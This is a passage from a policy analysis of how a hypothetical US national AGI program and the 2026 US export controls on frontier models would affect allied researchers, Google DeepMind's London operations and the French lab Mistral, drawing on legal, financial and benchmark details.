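| Foreign employee of Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Foreign employee of an approved US institution | Yes | No | No |
| Foreign employee of any other US company | Yes | Yes | No |
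| Allied company or government agency | Yes | Yes | No |

A British engineer at an approved American bank could now use Mythos 5, but a bank in London could not. The US government had approved certain foreigners because of where they worked, without extending that approval to their home countries. A national AGI program could use the same method to recruit allied researchers while excluding allied labs.

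Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Even an ally added to a later list would have permission to use the program's models only until the US withdrew it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, but only to a small group of partners. It had shown the model to the government beforehand, limited the release at officials' request and told them who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step before a wider release in the following weeks. Foreign customers had to wait, though the government had not publicly imposed export controls on the model.

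Washington's caution seems to have gone beyond Anthropic. The Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February during an argument over military uses of its models. Some observers suspected that the June letter was a punishment, although Sacks denied any connection. If they were right, the Anthropic ban would be weak evidence about policy toward allies. But Washington also held back GPT-5.6 from general release, and OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Defense Department.

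### The end of the ban

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he explained that his department had reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong users. Anthropic had trained an additional safety filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, and on June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad. Some allied cyber defenders may therefore have waited more than 18 days for access to Mythos 5.

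Anthropic also promised to give US officials computing power for their own tests, staff to work beside them, and earlier access to important new models. It made no similar promises to allied governments in that announcement. The crisis therefore tied the company more closely to the US government, although it remained a separate business and the government did not direct its research.

Allied pressure doesn't seem to have ended the ban. Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated a settlement that restored access to Fable 5 for everyone, including allies. Anthropic wanted to sell its models abroad, and the administration wanted American companies to lead the world market. A national AGI program might have neither motive, and it could keep its best model for government use without losing customers.

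The ban was also far easier to reverse than the McMahon Act, which kept Britain out of American nuclear work for 12 years. Congress had to amend that law, but Lutnick could lift the ban with another letter. This helped allies in June, but an official could also restore the controls within hours. The June 30 decision covered only these two models and left the department free to restrict others.

### Barring foreign staff or vetting them

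For two weeks in June, Anthropic's foreign employees could not legally use the company's best models. Officials had considered barring foreign staff at all American labs from frontier models, but left this out of the June 2 order because the companies objected, according to a report in The Information cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. An industry-wide bar would have forced many of them to stop work on the most important models. Some would probably have taken their knowledge to other countries, and allied labs might have gained more from this than from years of subsidies.

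NSPM-11 suggests a milder approach. In it, Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology, with help vetting staff as one option. Just Security proposes building on technology control plans, the written rules defense contractors and chipmakers already use to decide which employees may see controlled technology.

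The checks would depend on how much harm an employee could do. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government blacklists. People who run hacking or weapons tests on unreleased models would face questions about foreign travel, business interests and contacts with foreign officials. The strictest vetting would apply to the few who could copy the weights or remove a model's safeguards, and would continue for as long as they had that access. Labs would also record employees' questions to internal models and the models' answers, because a model can produce controlled information that isn't in any file.

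California law makes it hard for labs to investigate suspected spies. Employers that hire outside investigators must explain the inquiry to the employee, get written permission and let the employee request a copy of the report. Just Security's proposal would solve this problem, because the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation on whether to grant access.

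Vetting would probably favor researchers from allied countries. Current rules let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but include no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. British and Canadian researchers would therefore have a good chance of staying at American labs, which would make it harder for labs in London or Toronto to recruit them.

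A classified AGI program would be harder for allied researchers to join. Full US security clearances normally require American citizenship, so the program would have to make exceptions or persuade key researchers to become citizens. It could also divide the work and let allied citizens improve training methods without seeing the finished model, much as the Manhattan Project kept British scientists out of the plutonium factories.

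### British testers lose access and apparently regain it

Britain's AI Security Institute had the best claim to be a trusted partner. Leading labs had voluntarily let it test their models before release since 2023, but they could stop at any time. In September 2026, Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to add American and foreign partners.

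The reason, which emerged on September 24, was that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until US officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

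This was a request, and no one has reported a licence requirement behind it. Anthropic appears to have complied anyway. After what happened in June, a company had good reason to treat a White House request as close to an order. Outsiders also have less to challenge in court when the pressure is informal than when it comes in a letter threatening penalties.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again share unreleased models with the institute. According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the Telegraph credited private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and reported that the change covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters got no immediate comment from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing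 of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

If the report is right, British lobbying failed in June but worked in October, when Britain asked for much less. It had first wanted access for its citizens and companies, but in October it wanted access for one team of specialists, whose tests could also help the United States by revealing dangerous flaws. An ally negotiating with a national program might likewise do better by offering a useful service than by appealing to friendship.

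Sales to allies have continued. On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users and invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Early testing lets the British government learn what an American model can do, but it doesn't let Britain train one or run it independently. It also depends on labs wanting to release their models and have them checked first. A national program that kept its best model secret would not need those checks, so before the program began, Britain would have to negotiate a right to inspect the model.

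## What would happen to Google DeepMind's London operations?

A US national program could take over Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, without hiring most of the people who work on it in London. Alphabet already owns the models and the chips, and Washington can give orders to Alphabet. The London office would probably lose access to the newest model but keep its scientific research, while a small number of vetted researchers joined the program. Britain could make this slower and more expensive for Google, but it has no legal power that would secure it a working frontier model.

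### A London lab with a Californian owner

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking Google for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring.

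In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian AI research group. The merger put DeepMind in charge of its American owner's other AI work, and Hassabis ran the combined lab from London. The Bloomberg column *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (ThePrint, 2026) describes the combined lab as a "semi-autonomous republic" inside Alphabet.

That arrangement changed in August 2026, when Hassabis became chairman and Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations from Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said that power was moving to California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in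 London and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

Google DeepMind's British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, relies on other Alphabet companies for its staff and income. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, those companies employ its whole workforce and bill it for the cost. Its income, £1.3 billion that year, came from them paying it to do research. Its only physical property was furniture and fittings worth £176,000. Hassabis is not one of its two directors.

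### What is actually in London

Google does not disclose how many DeepMind staff work in London. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites estimates of 1,000 to 2,000. The Wikipedia article *Google DeepMind* gives about 6,000 staff worldwide in 2025, so London would have between a sixth and a third of them. The British company's staff bill of £1.01 billion would average about £500,000 per person for 2,000 staff and £1 million for 1,000, so the higher headcount seems more plausible, although the bill includes some other costs.

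Google doesn't break down the work on Gemini by office either, but London staff do contribute to it. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original scientists behind AlphaFold2, its protein-structure model, some of them to Gemini projects. Much of that team worked in London.

The training almost certainly happens elsewhere. DeepMind Technologies used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, an average of about 0.85 megawatts, while a large training cluster draws hundreds of megawatts. Apart from staff costs, the company's expenses were only about £100 million, less than the $191 million that Stanford's AI Index estimated for the computing behind the first Gemini Ultra model.

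Google trains Gemini on TPUs, chips it designs, in its own data centers, most of which are in the United States. It does not disclose where it keeps the weights of unreleased models. Some released models probably run in Britain, because Google has offered British customers a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of its smaller models, with all the processing done in the UK. Google also opened a data center in Hertfordshire in 2025, according to UKTN's *Hundreds of jobs cut at Google UK, accounts reveal* (2025).

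### If Google received the June letter

Suppose the Commerce Department sent Google a letter with the same terms it sent Anthropic on June 12, which barred foreign nationals everywhere from accessing two models. Suppose the letter covered the next Gemini model, which Google had trained but not released, and which staff in London and California were still testing and improving.

Google could comply more selectively than Anthropic, which couldn't check its customers' nationality. An unreleased model has no customers, and employers usually know their staff's nationality from passport and visa checks. Google could lock out its foreign employees within hours and let its American employees keep working.

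| Person | New model, first day | Older Gemini models | After an exemption like that of June 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Mountain View | Keeps access | Keeps access | Keeps access |
| Foreign employee in Mountain View | Loses access | Keeps access | Regains access |
| British or Italian employee in London | Loses access | Keeps access | Regains access if the exemption covers Google's overseas companies |
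| US citizen in London | Unclear | Keeps access | Probably regains access |
| Tester at Britain's AI Security Institute | Loses access | Keeps access | Still needs a licence |

An American employee in London is a hard case because export law considers both where people are and what nationality they hold. The June letter was about foreign nationals, but sending controlled technology out of the United States is normally an export to the country where it arrives, even if the recipient is American. Google's lawyers would probably lock that employee out until they knew whether the restrictions applied.

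Work in London that needs the new model would stop. Researchers there could not run safety tests on it, train it further to correct its behavior, or use it to write code. Staff in California would have to take over any of London's shifts supervising training runs. Work on weather forecasting, genomics and older Gemini models could continue.

It would be harder to tell which conversations between the offices were allowed. Lutnick's letter covered use of the models, so an engineer in California might still be able to discuss a training problem with a colleague in London. If officials also controlled the methods for building the models, that conversation could count as an export. Google would also have to separate its code. Its engineers wrote in 2016 that nearly all the company's software was in one shared repository, although Google can restrict access to parts of it.

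A two-week ban would be a nuisance, but during a six-month ban the London staff might miss most of the work on a new model, and Google would learn to manage without them.

If Google had already released the model, the damage would extend far beyond its own staff. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) warned that frequent bans would leave British companies that build on American models a step behind. Google would also face Anthropic's problem of checking users' nationality, but for far more users.

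### What Google could do

Google's best option would be to ask for a licence or exemption covering its own staff. Anthropic's foreign employees got one after 14 days. Google would need to check that the wording covers DeepMind's workforce, which other Alphabet companies employ. An exemption for employees of Google LLC, the main American company, might leave out people in London who have contracts with a British company.

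If officials refused to exempt everyone, Google could offer to vet the most important staff. It might start with a few dozen people who train and test the model and leave out those who only use it for coding. The others could still develop methods on smaller models and send those methods to California, where Americans would apply them to the large one. That would keep their expertise useful, but they would struggle to fix problems that appear only in a model they can't access.

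British researchers would still need a licence if they moved to California. US export rules usually treat permanent residents like citizens, so a green card might help, but getting one can take years.

Google could also divide the lab, keeping Gemini in the United States and giving London the scientific research, but some of that research would rely on Gemini. *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025) reported plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain, where robots directed by Gemini would make and examine hundreds of materials a day. London would have to run projects like this on an older Gemini model, and they would gradually fall behind the same research in America.

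### Which powers could Britain use?

Britain's investment-screening law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, doesn't cover deals completed before November 12, 2020, so ministers can't use it to reopen Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. An order or ordinary contract from Washington would leave Alphabet as DeepMind's owner, so ministers would have nothing obvious to review.

British ministers would have a much better case for intervening if Alphabet's ownership changed. The National Security and Investment Act counts indirect holdings, so a US government fund that took half of Alphabet, as Sanders proposed, would also gain control of the British subsidiary and need the British government's approval. A 5% stake would fall well below the 25% threshold for compulsory notification. Ministers can examine smaller deals that give a buyer "material influence", but a 5% stake might not meet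 that test either.

The act also covers some transfers of code and patents. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Ministers could try to block Google from moving intellectual property out of DeepMind Technologies. A company that breaks an order can be fined 5% of its worldwide revenue, which for Alphabet would have been about $17.5 billion in 2024. However, contract research usually belongs to whoever paid for it, so Google's other companies may already own most of what DeepMind has produced in London.

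Export controls would be a closer British equivalent to the American letter. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers can restrict electronic transfers of technology from the UK, and could require a licence before London sent AI code to California. This might slow Google down for a while, but it would also stop London staff from contributing to Gemini, so Britain would be helping to cut its own researchers off from the model.

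The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Britain used in the 1982 pipeline dispute, could for example let ministers forbid Google's British companies to hand documents to American officials. But ministers couldn't make Google's administrators in California restore a London employee's login.

Parliament could pass a new law. On one Saturday in April 2025, it gave ministers power to direct British Steel's operations, while the company's Chinese owner, Jingye, kept its shares. The government wanted to keep two blast furnaces running in Scunthorpe, England, but DeepMind has no equivalent asset. If the state nationalized DeepMind Technologies, it would get some office furniture and a claim to money owed by other Google companies (£459 million at the end of 2024). The company's workforce has contracts with a different employer.

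The British government would have more reason to seize Google's data centers in Britain, which contain useful chips and perhaps some model weights. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations to requisition property in a serious emergency, but Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days and they lapse after 30. A dispute over access to an AI model might not qualify as a serious emergency. Google could also erase or lock the weights remotely before anyone reached the building, and the newest model would probably not be stored there.

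Britain could make it easier for DeepMind's researchers to leave Google, though it can't force them to work for Britain. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind used non-compete clauses of up to a year for some UK staff, which California law doesn't allow. British ministers have considered limiting such clauses since 2023. A three-month limit would help new British labs hire DeepMind staff, but it would help Anthropic's and OpenAI's London offices just as much.

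### What Google has agreed with each government

Britain's main agreement with DeepMind would give the country little protection. The technology department, DSIT, published the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* in December 2025. DeepMind promised British scientists priority access to tools such as AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and promised the AI Security Institute priority access to its frontier models. It also agreed to explore a version of Gemini for government departments and another based on England's school curriculum.

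The memorandum is not legally binding and lasts 36 months. Hassabis signed it, but it defines "Google DeepMind" as Google LLC of Mountain View. It contains no promise to keep staff, computing power or weights in Britain. It gave Britain no legal way to insist on access when the White House asked American labs in September 2026 to hold new models back from the AI Security Institute.

Google made a more consequential agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. Nolan reports that it lets the military use Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) lists Google among eight companies that the Pentagon named on May 1 as having such agreements. Google still decides what to build, so this is not a national AGI program. But London staff help develop the models, and Google did not need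 Britain's permission to commit them to secret American work.

### The staff response

More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai, Google's chief executive, to reconsider the Pentagon deal. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he had lobbied senior managers and tried to stop Google from signing. He resigned in June.

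In October, Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had joined in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). An American program could lose people like her even if it allowed every foreign employee to join.

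London staff had begun a union drive in May. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google refused to recognize the Communication Workers Union and Unite voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body. The talks did not satisfy the staff. On November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on union recognition, to order a ballot covering about 1,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By December 1 organizers were preparing for a vote and put the number of people covered at 1,200.

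British law clearly binds Google on union recognition, whoever owns the company. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate new law has already required Google to admit recruiters from another union, Prospect, to its UK offices. If staff win their ballot, managers in Mountain View will have to bargain with them.

The scope of any bargaining is less clear. The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on automated killing. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), Google argues that negotiations can cover only matters such as hours and holiday pay. Google's legal argument is good, because compulsory union recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. British law also protects strikes over working conditions but not purely political ones, so a strike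 against joining an American program might be unlawful.

The staff's ability to leave gives them more influence than the ballot would. Steinhorn's sources said managers were very worried about staff leaving, and Google could not quickly replace people who know how to train frontier models. But the Pentagon agreement is still in force after the letter, the resignations and the union drive. If London staff threatened to leave over a national program, they might get better terms for themselves without changing Google's decision to take part.

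### A British asset or an American branch office?

People who call DeepMind a British asset point to the AI industry around it. *The new Square Mile*, a newsletter on British technology, relays the view that London has a thriving AI industry because Hassabis refused to move the lab to America. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing systems, left to found the London company Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Google also paid for years of research that an independent DeepMind might have struggled to afford.

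The opposing view is that Britain sold its best chance of having a frontier lab. The investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the government's AI taskforce, asked in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* whether Britain should buy DeepMind back. According to ThePrint's column, DeepMind would be among the largest companies on the London stock market if it accounted for just 1% of Alphabet's value. At that share, it would be worth about $44 billion, some 80 times what Google paid.

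DeepMind may also have crowded out British rivals by hiring so many of the available researchers that a London start-up would have had to outbid Google for much of its team. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks AI staff, found that DeepMind made 49% of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23 among the companies it follows.

Later figures don't support the crowding-out argument very well. DeepMind's share had fallen to 18.6% by 2025–26, which should have helped British competitors, but the main beneficiaries were Mistral and Anthropic. Britain also seems to have lacked companies that could offer these researchers enough money and computing power, though Silver's funding round suggests this is starting to change.

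DeepMind has given Britain skilled people, tax revenue and new companies, but the British government has not gained a frontier lab it can direct. DeepMind does not hold power independently of Google, so a US program that took control of Google would gain a frontier lab without Britain losing one of its own.

### What each outcome would require

Partition, with Gemini in America and other research in London, would require the least action. Washington could impose it with one letter, and Google could carry it out by changing access permissions. Kavukcuoglu already runs the lab from California. Google would lose the help of perhaps a sixth to a third of DeepMind's staff on its most important models, so it would have good reason to ask for exemptions. If the government refused, Google could probably continue developing the models without those staff.

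Absorbing the whole London office would be harder. Washington would have to admit more than a thousand people, many of them neither American nor British, to a program it wanted to keep secret. Some would fail vetting and others would refuse to do military work. The program could instead take the few dozen people it needed most, who would work either in London under strict controls or in the United States with special permission. Partial absorption is likely because it would give Washington most of the benefit without the trouble of admitting everyone.

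An exemption for Britain would require a political decision that US officials refused to make in June. One precedent is AUKUS, the security pact that the United States, Britain and Australia announced in September 2021. Three years later, the United States exempted much of the defense trade between the three countries from its arms-export licensing. Congress had to change the law first, and Britain and Australia had to show that their own controls were strict enough. Three years is too long to wait during a training run, so Britain would have to negotiate its exemption before a program began. An exemption for British citizens alone would leave out many people in the London office, including Italians such as Liguori.

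Researchers and engineers are already leaving DeepMind, but few of their moves strengthen Britain. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki. A ban on foreigners at all American labs would make those jobs much less attractive to people who wanted to stay in London, so more of them might join Ineffable Intelligence or Mistral.

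That could happen on a large scale only if the ban outlasted their non-compete clauses and the new employers had a great deal of money. Silver's $1.1 billion would cover about nine months of DeepMind Technologies' 2024 expenses, which were almost entirely for staff, and would leave nothing for chips.

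## What would happen to Mistral?

Mistral would probably stay French and outside a US national program, but it would fall further behind the frontier each year. An American buyer would need the French government's approval, and the program would gain little from buying a company whose best model anyone can download. Exclusion from the program might bring Mistral more European money and customers. But Mistral trained its best model on about 4,000 American chips, and it would need many times more of them to become an independent center of AI power.

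### Shareholders, sales and the French army

Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in the company in exchange for about 11% of its shares and an advisory seat on its strategic committee.

Samsung Electronics led Mistral's next funding round a year later. It brought in €3 billion and valued the company at just over €21 billion, almost twice as much as before, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists the American firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, BlackRock and Nvidia among the other investors. European public money came from Luxembourg, the French state investment bank Bpifrance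 and the Scaleup Europe Fund, a European Commission initiative that co-led the round (Stanciuc, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, 2026).

The announcement doesn't give anyone's stake or voting rights. If the whole €3 billion bought new shares, the round's investors together got about 14% of the company, so Samsung got less than that. ASML's original 11% would have shrunk to about 9.5%, not counting whatever it bought in the new round. Bloomberg estimated in 2025 that each founder had at least 8%. The founders' share of the votes could be larger than their share of the company, because French law lets a company of Mistral's type write its own voting rules.

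Mensch told the Financial Times in February 2026 that Mistral's annualized sales were more than $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. He expected them to pass $1 billion by the end of 2026.

The French state is a customer of Mistral as well as a shareholder. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the military use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. The agreement also covers some public research bodies, including the atomic energy commission.

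### How good its best model is

Mistral launched its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on October 6, 2026, and published the weights on October 29. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, combines nine evaluations into one index. The index scores in the table are from October 27, except Mistral's, which is from early November.

| Model | Country | Score | Weights public by December? |
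|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | US | 58 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | US | 57 | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon | US and UK | 50 | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model | US | 36 | No |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | China | 32 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 | Yes |

*Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026), which used an earlier version of the index, reports that Large 4 is still the best model from outside the United States and China. But it scores less than half as much as the leader, and the leading models have improved since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a related index that tracks progress over time. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led that index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the American frontier.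 Mistral must be further behind, though Raschka doesn't give a figure for it. Large 4 is weakest in science, where Raschka puts it at 13 out of 100.

Mistral advertised Large 4 as the best open-weight model for coding, partly because it scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Six days later, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis had already scored at 67%.

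Mistral's lead over American open-weight models lasted about a month. On December 1, Amazon released the weights of Ergo. Amazon (2026), which draws on both its own tests and public results, reports that Ergo scored 74% on one coding benchmark, compared with 59% for Mistral's Large 4. On a set of scientific tasks, Ergo scored 21% and Large 4 scored 3%.

Cybersecurity is the exception. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 82%, higher than any other model, on a test of reproducing a real software vulnerability and then fixing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) points out that the result therefore partly measures willingness to do the task rather than skill. A French agency under attack might care more about willingness, especially after the June ban cut allied defenders off from Anthropic's models.

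### What Mistral gets from the United States

Mistral owns more of its equipment than most AI start-ups do. It says it trained Large 4 in its own European data centers and runs one version of the service there without relying on any other digital provider. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to put 13,800 Nvidia chips in a data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. It is also spending €1.2 billion on a site in Sweden that should open in 2027.

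Mistral also sells through American companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer its models on their clouds. The Large 4 licence requires any company that sells the model as a service to make a commercial deal with Mistral. Washington could cut each of these links separately. The times below are rough estimates.

| If Washington cut off | What would stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| New Nvidia chips | Expansion, including any part of the Swedish site still waiting for chips | At the next delivery |
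| US cloud companies | Sales through Microsoft, Amazon and Google | The same day |
| US customers | Their payments | Days under a ban, months if contracts simply ran out |
| US investors | Their share of the next funding round | Perhaps autumn 2027, since Mistral raised money in September of both 2025 and 2026 |

Losing the US cloud platforms would be inconvenient, but Mistral could survive it because customers could move to its own service or run the weights themselves. Losing American customers might hurt Mistral less than it would hurt most software companies, since many of the clients it names, such as Airbus and ASML, are European. American investors couldn't take back money they had already paid in, and Samsung and the European funds have shown that others will invest.

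Chips are the serious problem, because Mistral has no good alternative to Nvidia. AMD, its main rival, is also American. China's Huawei makes the Ascend AI chips, but the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere could break American export rules. No European company sells a chip that could replace Nvidia's for training large models.

Under a chip ban, Mistral could still serve the French army and Airbus at first. But if American labs doubled their computing power every year while Mistral's stayed flat, Mistral's computing power relative to theirs would fall to a quarter of its present level after two years.

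### What Mistral and Paris mean by independence

Mensch told the Financial Times in the same February interview that Europe had realised it depended too much on American digital services. He presented Mistral's models, software and computing power as an alternative independent of American companies.

President Macron has personally promoted Mistral. In February 2025 he urged television viewers to download its chatbot, Le Chat, instead of OpenAI's ChatGPT. That June he appeared in Paris with Mensch and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and called their plan for a European AI cloud part of France's fight for sovereignty.

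The sceptics' main objection is that the cloud was going to use Nvidia chips. Mistral defines sovereignty as control over data, models, private computing power, and the AI systems a customer has in use, which leaves out who makes the chips. That definition is sensible for a bank that worries about a supplier raising prices or reading its files, but chips are the most important dependency for a government worried about an American embargo.

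In 2023 Mistral and the French government lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act, partly on the grounds that strict rules would hold back European champions. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had worked on the act, complained that the talk of European champions had been a front for American big tech. The investment looks less important now, because it was 0.5% of what Mistral raised in September 2026, and Microsoft is not among the investors named in that round.

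### Would Washington buy it?

The US program could afford to buy Mistral, whose valuation is about a quarter of what a modern Manhattan Project would spend in a year. But Mensch said at Davos in January 2025 that the company was not for sale and that he planned to list it on the stock market.

France could also block a sale. A foreign investor needs the economy minister's approval to take control of a French company in a sensitive sector, and an investor from outside the European Economic Area also needs it to exceed 25% of the voting rights. A deal made without the required approval is void. The rules cover AI research if it serves an activity on an official list, which includes defense work. Mistral's contract with the army would make it easy to show that its research qualifies.

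France used this power in 2020 to stop Teledyne, an American company, from buying Photonis, which makes night-vision components for the military. Mistral is better known and more valuable, so a minister would find it even harder to approve a sale. A future French government could still trade its approval for a place in the American program.

The screening law would give Mistral less protection against a deal that didn't involve buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a Californian AI start-up, and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Microsoft didn't buy Inflection, which carried on as a much smaller business. If an American lab tried this with Mistral, French officials would have to argue that the lab was acquiring part of the business.

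Mistral's strongest protection may be that it has little the program needs. American officials can already download Large 4, and American companies have better models. The program might want a few dozen of Mistral's researchers, and perhaps its data centers. If the US aimed to stop a rival project from growing, a chip ban would cost less than buying Mistral.

A treaty could bring Mistral into the program with French consent, perhaps as a licensed seller of the kind Belfield proposes. Mistral already has the customers and data centers for that role. But Macron's government would find this arrangement hard to accept, because it has spent years presenting Mistral as proof that France doesn't need to depend on anyone else's models.

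### Would exclusion help it?

Mistral sells independence from American AI, so it should benefit if the US government cuts off access to that AI, and it expects to. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company was pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed models.

The link between the US ban in June and Mistral's fundraising is harder to show. Dutch IT Channel's *Mistral AI wil 3 miljard euro ophalen bij investeerders* reported on June 16, four days after the ban, that Mistral was in talks to raise about €3 billion at a valuation of about €20 billion. Investors rarely get that far in four days, so the talks probably began before the ban. The final valuation was slightly higher. The ban may have helped to close the deal, but Mistral was already on course to raise most of the money.

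A permanent cutoff would have a larger effect than an 18-day one. European ministries and banks that lost American models would need a replacement quickly, and many would refuse to use a Chinese one. European governments would also have a stronger case for spending public money on Mistral.

Competitors would still limit how much Mistral gained. A company that only wanted independence from Washington could run the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines and get a much better model than Mistral Large 4. Anyone who had downloaded Ergo could keep using it whatever the US government did. However, a national program would probably stop American companies from publishing new weights at that level. Within a year or two, buyers who rejected Chinese models might have nothing newer than Mistral's.

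### What it would need to become a pole

*Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Large 4 took roughly two months to train on 4,000 Nvidia chips; Mistral puts the number of chips at 3,800. Each chip can in theory do about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and labs typically get about 40% of that. This works out to about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, close to Belfield's figure for GPT-4, a model from 2023.

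The training limit in MacAskill's treaty would restrict Mistral less than it first appears, because Mistral would need more than two years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations on all 13,800 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel. If France stayed out of the treaty, losing the right to buy frontier chips would hurt Mistral much sooner.

Mistral is short of money as well as chips. Its March loan came to about $60,000 per chip. At that price, even if Mistral spent all of the €3 billion from September on chips, it could buy fewer than 60,000. In 2025, Oracle planned to buy about 400,000 Nvidia chips for a single OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas.

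Moonshot's success suggests that a lab can get fairly close to the frontier without full access to the best chips. American export controls restrict Moonshot's access, yet its model was only about three months behind in December. Better training methods might therefore close some of Mistral's gap without any new hardware. But in February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese labs of using fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If that explains much of Moonshot's progress, a US program that kept its best models secret would make it harder for any lab to catch up in the same way.

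In May 2025 Mistral announced plans for a much larger site, a campus at Fouju, near Paris, with Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Emirati investment fund MGX. The campus is meant to reach 1.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the 1.2 planned for Abilene, and the first part should start running in 2028. If the US began a national program before then and stopped chip exports to France, Mistral could have the buildings and electricity but no chips.

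## What would happen to labs in Canada and Japan?

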